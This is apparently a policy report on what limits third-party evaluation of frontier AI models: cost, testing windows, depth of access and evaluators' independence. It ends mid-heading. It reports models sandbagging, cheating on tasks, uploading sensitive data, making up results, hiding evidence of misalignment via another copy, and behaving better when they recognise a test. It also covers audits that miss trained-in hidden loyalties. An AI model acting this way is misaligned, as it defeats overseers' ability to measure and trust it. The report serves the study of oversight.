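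In October the company switched to harder tests and now emphasises the average cost per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this cost ranged from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1 among ten of the highest-scoring models. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

These averages give some benchmarks more weight than others, so multiplying them by the number of tasks doesn't give the total bill. The token counts allow a rough estimate. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens, which cost $11,000 at Anthropic's price of $40 per million. It also read 28.3 billion tokens, because an agent normally rereads its earlier work at every step. If nearly all of that input qualified for Anthropic's 98% discount on cached tokens, it added about $4,500, bringing the total to roughly $15,500.

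Evaluators can save money by running a model at a lower effort setting, but the result may understate what the model can do. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities need to use the highest setting, since an attacker could pay for it too.

In an earlier project, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The leaderboard's total later reached about $46,000 for 242 runs, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks at roughly $800. These benchmarks differ from those used to test Fable 5.2,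 so the comparison is loose, but the most capable models now cost much more to test thoroughly.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, a September model, at about 15% of the cost per task. This helps people study last year's abilities, but it helps much less with frontier evaluation, where the model is always new and the tasks have to get longer to challenge it.

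### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks, runs a model on each one five times and uses 2 million tokens per attempt. The evaluation takes 2 billion tokens, which cost $20,000 at an assumed $10 per million.

The price is the least certain part of this calculation. Kapoor and Stroebl's bill works out to $16 per million tokens, but the rough estimate for Fable 5.2 is about 54 cents, because almost all of its tokens were cached input. At 54 cents, the same run would cost about $1,100. So agent tests can cost from about a thousand dollars to tens of thousands, depending on the model and how much text it rereads.

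For this money, the evaluator gets a pass rate with some random error. If the model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). With 200 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, that is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side. Because *n* is under the square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks, so the evaluator would need 800 tasks and $80,000.

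Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for new tasks. If the model always passes or always fails a given task, four more attempts at it add no information, and the error stays at 3.5 points. If all the tasks are equally hard for the model, a repeat attempt is as informative as a new task, and the error falls to 1.6 points. Real tests usually fall between these two cases. An evaluator could get the smaller error for the same token bill by trying 1,000 different tasks once each, but would first have to write another 800 tasks.

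Published rankings often rely on small sets of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, with three attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. The standard error of Astra's score is between 3.3 and 5.8 points, so the four-point gap is weak evidence that Astra is better, even after accounting for both models having faced the same tasks.

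Tuning the harness reduces the number of usable tasks further. If the evaluator holds back 20–30% of the 200 tasks for the final run, as the International Network's guide suggests, only 40 to 60 count towards the score, and the error is 6 to 8 points.

Good tasks can cost far more than the tokens. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each and compete with the Russian and North Korean governments for them (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 50 to 100 times the token bill in the example. One frontier developer suggested to Canal that its model could look for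 new flaws on the open internet instead, but that is hard to recommend after the Hugging Face breach.

A government that wants to help evaluators financially might therefore do better to pay for tasks and the experts who write them than to buy chips, which don't reduce the API fees for testing a closed model.

### Time and quotas

Developers usually limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. At an assumed limit of 1 million, the 2-billion-token run takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. If five testers share the limit equally, each one's run takes nearly seven days.

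| Tasks, with five attempts at each | Cost at $10 per million tokens | Standard error at a 50% pass rate | Time with the whole quota | Time with a fifth of the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5,000 | 7.1 points | 8 hours | 1.7 days |
| 200 | $20,000 | 3.5 points | 33 hours | 6.9 days |
| 800 | $80,000 | 1.8 points | 5.6 days | 28 days |

The errors in the table count each task once, so they are somewhat conservative. The times assume that nothing breaks and the evaluator needs only one run. Fable 5.2's benchmark run would take about 20 days at the same limit if the developer counted cached input in full.

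Faster software would not help evaluators when a quota limits their requests. Kapoor and Stroebl's harness cut the time for a test from weeks to hours by spreading it over hundreds of virtual machines, but a quota applies however many machines send the requests. A larger budget doesn't help much either, because no other company sells access to the model before its release.

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they often share one rate-limited connection with other testers, so they soon reach its cap and can't finish a large evaluation before release. Some said they were getting days with a model when they used to get weeks.

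The public record on testing windows is patchy. The blogger miclchen collected the disclosed windows in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model's help and checking only some of the results. Most of the disclosures come from developers' system cards or evaluators' reports.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
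| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

These windows are short but have not shrunk steadily. METR had less time with o1-preview in 2024 than with GPT-5 a year later. The list has no entries after April 2026, so it can't confirm or refute what testers told Axios that summer.

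Almost none of the windows meets the EU code's standard of 20 business days. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard says evaluators often need at least that long for substantially new systems. GPT-5 came closest, because METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release, though it's unclear whether its access lasted until then. A tester sharing the example's quota with four others could have finished the 200-task run in SecureBio's eight days, with about a day left to find mistakes and write a report. The 800-task run would have taken the full four weeks before GPT-5's release.

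The clearest case of time preventing an evaluation is Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, so it declined to give a formal assessment. More chips would not have changed that decision, because the work needed researchers' time.

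Changes in how models behave have also made evaluation slower. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators then have to read the transcripts and decide which successes are real, as METR's reviewers did with GPT-5.4.

Once a model is released, evaluators no longer face the deadline, but the model may soon be out of date. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports. An evaluator who began a month-long study the day GPT-6 Sol was released would have published it three weeks after the model was replaced.

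Starting earlier would help more. OpenAI's September plan to let outsiders assess models during training did not name a partner or set terms, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). The embedded assessments the company announced in November include some of this work. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are much longer than any window in the table, but a long stay is of limited use if the company restricts what Apollo can see.

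### What no budget can buy

Companies choose whether to give evaluators access to their private models, so "you have to stay on their good side", Chan said. He told Axios that short windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream of this problem".

He is largely right about windows and quotas. The developer sets both and could extend the test or raise the limit, although giving testers more capacity leaves less for its own staff and customers. His argument is weaker for benchmarks, because an unpublished software flaw would cost $50,000 even if a law guaranteed every evaluator a month with every model.

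For many tests, money makes no difference without the developer's consent. No price list includes an unreleased checkpoint, the hidden chain of thought, the internal activity of a closed model, or the logs that show whether a company's monitoring works. (How much evaluators learn from this deeper access is a separate question.)

Even paying customers may not get the model they want to test. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with its public safeguards, which can send sensitive requests to Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of the index tasks, mostly science questions. On one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, the share was 9%, and the run cost about $2,200, more than for any model the company had tested before. The published score therefore mixes the answers of two models. This matters little for a general ranking, but a test of biological weapons knowledge would presumably trigger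 the safeguards far more often. An evaluator would need Anthropic's agreement to turn them off.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work, also sees access as a problem. In a call for proposals that offered "substantial funding" for difficult new benchmarks, it warned that third-party evaluators already face "significant access constraints" and that tighter security will make access harder. As a funder, it has little reason to exaggerate a problem that grants can't easily solve, so its warning is evidence that permission matters. But it also listed two problems that it expected money to help with, inadequate benchmarks and the immature science of testing, and it didn't rank permission above them.

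Surveys provide only indirect evidence. The best known, *The Main Resource Is the Human* (Musser, Gelles and colleagues, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, who reported a shortage of skilled people as a constraint more often than a shortage of compute. But it covered AI researchers in general, few of whom needed a company's permission to do their work, and it came before agents made testing so expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 survey did not compare the shortage of GPUs with the difficulty of getting access to closed models. Bucknall and Trager's 2023 interviews are more relevant, since some researchers had dropped projects because they lacked suitable access. There seems to be no newer survey in which model evaluators rank money, time and permission.

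### Which limit comes first for whom

Money is usually the main limit for a university group. The group can open an account and start testing a released model the same day, but a full set of agent benchmarks on Fable 5.2 would cost about 15 times the $1,000 in credits that Anthropic and OpenAI normally offer. Most respondents to the 2024 survey had no cloud budget to cover the difference. Public computing power helps most when a group studies open-weight models, because it then needs chips instead of API credits. It can't fully replace an API budget, because the best open-weight models scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' index in October, compared with 58 for the leader. Permission is the main limit only for groups whose work breaks the usage policies, such as those that study jailbreaks, because they could lose their accounts before they spend much.

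For specialist nonprofits such as METR and Apollo, by contrast, the first limit is permission. They have staff, donors and their own tasks, and developers often supply the tokens. They can afford a $20,000 run, but they could not buy another week with Opus 4.6. Even when a developer agrees to a test, it usually limits their access to a short window or a low quota. Work like Canal's is an exception because the tasks themselves cost millions. These nonprofits would gain more from a guaranteed 20 business days of access and their own quota than from time on a public supercomputer.

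The British AI Security Institute has a large budget and priority on a national supercomputer, so time limits its ordinary tests most. Its deepest tests take several weeks, and it had three working days with Opus 4.6. In September 2026 permission was the main limit, because the White House request kept some new models from the institute, as Kelly reported. The American centre probably gets access more easily, since developers can hardly ignore the government that regulates them, but its budget is small and it may have too few staff to use that access.

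## Whether deeper access changes what evaluators find

Deeper access takes longer to negotiate and use, so evaluators need to know whether it changes their results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case that it does, arguing that evaluators with black-box access, who see only a model's outputs, can miss hidden flaws. It argued that a rigorous audit should also look inside the model to learn why it behaves as it does. Nearly two years later, Brundage and colleagues still described black-box access as typical of outside evaluations.

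### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, which they match to the EU code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". Each level combines access to the model with information and time, because evaluators need time to use the access and information.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries, including to checkpoints and a safeguards-off version; raw chain of thought; safety filters the evaluator can switch off | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the safety filters' responses | Adds all internal activity and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and full access to the filters |
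| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions, a list of safeguards and their performance, and brief statements about internal tests | Adds the settings used to run the model and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
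| Tests it makes possible | Basic prompting and attacks, which find obvious weaknesses | Tailored tests and harder attacks on the safeguards | Tests of the limits of a model's ability, searches for hidden behaviour, and checks of the developer's own results |
| When it might be suitable | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

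AL1 already gives evaluators much more access than a paying customer gets. Charnock and colleagues believe the EU code requires at least AL1, but few evaluators have had 20 business days with a model before its release. The researchers think developers could provide AL2 today. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model, though OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire covers model internals.

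Charnock and colleagues based their access levels on published practice and expert judgement. They did not test the same model at each level to see how the findings changed. The evidence on how access affects findings comes from separate studies of each kind of access.

### What each kind of access adds

Testing a model with its safeguards off lets evaluators measure abilities that refusals can hide. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making a biological weapon, and the experts' consensus answers score 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right. An evaluator with only the ordinary version could not tell whether the model had matched the experts. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals,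 which removes this uncertainty. However, the resulting score describes the underlying model, and OpenAI stresses that such tests don't show how its public products ordinarily behave.

The raw chain of thought can reveal what a model intended, which its actions may not. OpenAI asked another model to look for problems in Sol's work, such as deleting a user's changes. That model did substantially better when it could read Sol's reasoning than when it saw only actions and final answers. But reasoning without the answers can mislead. When its tools failed, Sol sometimes planned to be open about the failure and then presented unverified work as finished. Models may also learn to control how they write their reasoning. When OpenAI told Sol to follow a rule about this, such as avoiding certain words, Sol succeeded in 1.3% of chains of thought about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.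 The rate is very low, but a further rise would make the chain of thought less reliable as evidence.

Token probabilities mainly save evaluators time. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs 100 attempts to estimate that chance with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, while one with token probabilities can read it from a single query. The saving is larger for rare behaviour, since an answer the model gives once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the time saved could partly make up for a short testing window. Token probabilities help much less with agents, whose success depends on thousands of tokens and on what their tools return.

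Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting does not. This matters if a model performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one team could detect sandbagging in models trained by another. The first team trained five versions of an open-weight model, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging.

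The second team received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing. But training on a single correct answer from the test was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Fine-tuning therefore seems very useful for measuring what a model can do, but less useful for detecting sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to correct than models that decide to do so themselves. They also had only one team of investigators, so the scores are a rough guide.

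Evaluators can read a model's internal activity with probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise patterns associated with, for example, deception. In the same exercise, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests and did significantly better than black-box methods. They also wrongly flagged models that were not sandbagging, and the investigators found it hard to judge how far to trust them.

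Training records let an evaluator look for the cause of a behaviour that may never appear in a test. In small experiments for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a political loyalty into a model. Black-box audits missed the loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, but a check of the training data flagged some of the examples responsible. Developers have rarely shared such records. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outside evaluators more than the general description of training data in AL1.

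### What the extra access did for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what an evaluator can do with roughly AL1 model access. OpenAI gave METR the railfree version and the raw chain of thought, along with updated answers to its risk questionnaire and descriptions of incidents from OpenAI's own use of the model.

METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses strategies the task forbids.

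Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Excluding those attempts didn't help, because it left METR with no data for several of those tasks.

The extra access fixed some problems. METR could use the version that didn't refuse to check whether refusals were lowering the score. The chain of thought showed that Sol was reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI's unpublished benchmark scores gave METR something to rely on besides its own estimate.

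METR couldn't determine from any of this how long a task Sol could complete without cheating, and access to the weights probably wouldn't have helped. METR needed tasks with fewer loopholes, or time to try different instructions, since it believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. An evaluator could test the effect of wording through an ordinary API.

OpenAI did find out from internal data whether Sol behaved this way only in tests. It took its staff's coding sessions, had Sol continue them, and simulated the tools' responses. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 cases, Sol did something "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", including uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. Sol did this more often than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI attributes partly to Sol's greater persistence. Outsiders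 could not have run this test without the staff's sessions.

Some incidents OpenAI described to METR were more worrying because Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR had focused on Sol's abilities rather than its motives. An embedded assessment is the place to test whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a more careful model.

### When a model recognises the test

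Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with AVERI, argued that models' tendency to behave better when they recognise a test weakens all black-box tests for dangers such as deception. Evaluators can sometimes tell that a model has recognised a test because it says so in its chain of thought. If it doesn't, they need another way to find out.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that a model can recognize it is being tested without saying so. The model mentioned that it was being tested in 0.8% of cases, but its internal activity suggested unspoken recognition in 6.5%. Anthropic also used a different method, which translates internal activity into text, and found signs of unspoken recognition 16% of the time. These methods don't measure quite the same thing, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it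 is.

Apollo Research had a similar difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model mentioned in 16% of samples that its alignment was being tested, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol might have recognised fewer tests or might only have mentioned them less often. A model can also recognise a test without understanding its purpose. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples.

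The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from o3's reasoning, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts into other samples, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which an evaluator with an ordinary API could not have done. But it did not require reading the model's internal activity, so it supports giving evaluators access to the chain of thought more than it supports giving them white-box access.

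Studies of open-weight models give more direct support for examining a model's internals. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B and correctly identified current safety evaluations as tests. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most of the open-weight models almost never mentioned a test, so reading their chains of thought would have told an evaluator very little. Some newer models mention tests more often. Bharadwaj, summarising work by Goodfire and the AI Security Institute, writes that this makes the models look safer than they are.

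Probes can therefore help evaluators detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested, but they don't show whether the model acts on that recognition. Correcting for it is harder. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, worked in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, but the AI Security Institute's trial on GLM-5 cast doubt on how well steering isolates the effect of recognition.

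Several other results make a steered test hard to interpret. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) used steering to make three open-weight models more or less aware of tests, and the size and direction of the change in their behaviour depended on the model and the task. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that making gpt-oss-20b more eager to please increased its recognition of tests about as much as steering it towards scheming did. An internal signal that a model recognises a test therefore may not mean that the model is scheming.

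A model that recognises a test can still interpret its purpose in different ways. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, an open-weight Qwen model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. If an evaluator suppresses both thoughts at once, the effects may partly cancel out.

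A simple prompt can sometimes reduce a model's reaction to being tested more than steering, which changes the model's internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produced a certain marker more often when a prompt looked like a test. Adding a line to the instructions saying that the model was not being evaluated reduced the marker to almost zero, and steering worked less well. A more capable model might treat such a line as false, but an evaluator can try it without special access.

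More realistic tests are another option. OpenAI found almost no reasoning about tests or grading when Sol continued real conversations and coding sessions. The AI Security Institute has built a tool that imitates a coding agent's working environment inside an AI company. These methods need real data or detailed knowledge of how people use a model, and the developer can share either without giving access to the weights. Evaluators may also be able to improve their own tasks. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a task's plausibility mattered more than the realism of the surrounding scenario.

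Apollo is probably right that evaluators should assume a strong model may recognise their tests. White-box access helps them detect this recognition, but doesn't yet give them a reliable way to calculate what the result would have been without it. A steered run is still useful as a second test, because if the model behaves much worse, evaluators have reason to distrust the original result. That doesn't mean the new result is accurate.

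Apollo Research's most persuasive request is that developers give outside evaluators the same kinds of access their own testers used, unless they can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Anthropic used steering in its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and outsiders who can't do the same can't check Anthropic's findings.

### When shallow access is enough

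Black-box tests have practical advantages that deeper access doesn't remove. They are cheap, and an evaluator can run the same questions on models from several companies. Internal methods usually need more preparation for each model. OpenAI, for example, trains and tunes separate classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity. Testing the ordinary product also comes closest to what users encounter, because the product includes the filters and instructions that a safeguards-off version leaves out.

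The strongest evidence for this view comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's behaviour using different sets of tools. It made 16 attempts per model with each set, with ten guesses per attempt.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat. The three best black-box tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools for reading or changing internal activity did worse overall than those three. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were relatively easy to investigate, but often made results worse on harder ones. One method meant to make the models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%.

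This is good evidence that interpretability tools are immature, but weaker evidence that evaluators need only a public account. The best black-box tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. They also let the investigator write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or use the model without the chat format. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer these options, so an outside evaluator might have to ask the developer for access to them. The improvement also largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to investigate.

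The investigator, a fairly small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, may have been part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes had useful evidence but didn't use it or drew no conclusion from it. Human experts or a stronger model might get more from the same tools.

How much access an evaluator needs depends largely on whether the aim is to show that a problem exists or that it doesn't. If a model finds a serious software flaw or gives a user dangerous instructions, that proves it can, and seeing its internal activity would add little. Shallow access is also enough to test how a released product treats its users, such as whether it refuses harmless requests or gives worse answers in some languages. It is enough for broad comparisons between models too, as long as their safeguards don't block many of the questions.

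An evaluator needs deeper access to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The model might have failed a test because it refused, because the prompts were poor, or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Testing a version without safeguards and fine-tuning the model address these possibilities fairly directly, so evaluators of dangerous abilities should probably ask for these kinds of access first. Developers would also have less reason to worry about theft than if they shared the model's weights.

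The claim that a model has no hidden aims is the hardest to support. Internal activity and training records can reveal problems that outputs don't, but no current method can show that none remain. Deeper access still helps, because evaluators can check several kinds of evidence against one another and are less likely to miss a problem that appears in only one.

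## Whether evaluators can be independent of the company that supplies their access

Only the developer can give outsiders deeper access to a closed model, so evaluators who rely on that access have more to lose if they annoy the company. No AI developer owns or governs METR or Transluce, but both can still depend on developers for money, compute, continued access or permission to publish.

### Four kinds of dependence

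Payment is the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. An evaluator hoping for another contract may avoid tests the client would dislike, interpret ambiguous results in the client's favor, or understate bad ones. Consulting work, shares and job offers can influence individual staff in the same way.

Relying on a developer for compute mostly affects which tests an evaluator runs. A developer that donates tokens decides how many long agent runs the evaluator can do, and these runs often reveal the most about a dangerous ability. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR uses tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that stopped supplying tokens could therefore also slow down projects unrelated to its own models.

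Evaluators can refuse a company's fee and still do their work, but they need access to its models. This dependence is harder to see than a financial one because it involves no payment and nobody has to make a threat. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may postpone a sensitive subject or settle a disagreement in private.

Requiring evaluators to get the developer's permission to publish mainly affects what readers learn, because the developer may remove a conclusion or the evidence for it. It can also affect which tests evaluators choose, since an evaluator with six weeks has less reason to spend two of them on a result that will never be published.

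### Transluce's terms with OpenAI

Transluce published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI on 13 November 2026, before the work began. Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot. This removes the most direct financial reason to please OpenAI, but Transluce has to pay salaries from other sources.

OpenAI pays for the compute and provides the devices, infrastructure and desks. Transluce therefore depends on OpenAI for compute, which would be hard to avoid because outsiders can't run OpenAI's internal models on their own machines. Transluce may use some of its own software and tests, which gives it some control over the method.

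Each member of the embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. The screening could help independence if it catches someone who owns OpenAI shares. But a company could also use such a clause to keep out a known critic, and the published terms don't require OpenAI to explain a rejection.

Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. To offset this dependence, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so a refusal would at least embarrass OpenAI somewhat.

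OpenAI will see the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce keeps editorial control and can say publicly if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is stricter because it covers all such results, even those with harmless details.

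The committee will receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers can't keep a finding from the people who oversee them. This reduces the dependence on permission, but it doesn't help the public directly, and the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

Transluce's strongest incentive to soften its criticism of OpenAI may come from outside these clauses. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. The pilot runs from early December to about mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates for the broader assessment.

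### What other evaluators disclose

METR and Apollo Research have also described how far a developer can control their reports. The table compares their terms with Transluce's.

| Evaluation | What the developer can remove or block | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | Anything that depended only on public information |
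| METR on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

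For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on an informal understanding with OpenAI. The later agreements give evaluators an explicit right to describe the restrictions. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency".

These notices can be reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The notice on METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic was much less reassuring. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is plausible, but in a study of how fast a company's research is going, the same reason could justify withholding almost any interesting number. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which helps readers decide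 how much to trust the conclusion but doesn't let them check it.

In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for a narrower rule. Developers would have a limited time to request redactions, and could request them only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce's terms use the much broader wording "other non-public information".

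METR accepts access and tokens from the companies it evaluates but no other compensation, while OpenAI offers its outside testers a fee or credits. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent and has chosen METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture has sold services built on Claude under a partnership with Anthropic since late 2025, so it seems unlikely to meet the forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

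Goodfire's position at OpenAI is the most complicated. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. According to a report in The Information, relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may mean that OpenAI's money doesn't easily sway Goodfire, but a company that OpenAI has considered buying is not at arm's length from it.

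### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, its access and the transparency of its work. The standard requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as shares in the developer, and say whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

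METR used the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report. Transluce used it for an evaluation of how models handle mental health and will document its OpenAI pilot in the same way. SecureBio has adopted the standard in its principles. Some of this early support comes from organizations that helped write the standard. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) credits METR's staff with contributing to AEF-1.

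*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares the standard with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science and argues that it has large gaps. The employment question covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer on the checklist was still "No", although METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report. The journal PNAS requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years. A similar rule would have covered a METR staff member who had recently left OpenAI before working on the Frontier Risk Report.

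AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but could go ahead with its work at OpenAI. American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing drug maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Bak-Coleman points out that evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't remove evaluators' hope of future access.

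Bak-Coleman concludes that developers have captured these evaluators. The examples show that an evaluator can complete the checklist honestly and still leave out something most readers would want to know, but they don't prove capture, since none shows that a conflict changed a finding. The checklist could easily add questions about job talks and recent employers. The protocols for OpenAI's pilots already include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so they may go further than AEF-1 on this point.

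Official rules could eventually replace a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on how to define independence and qualifications for outside evaluators, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### What client payment does to auditors

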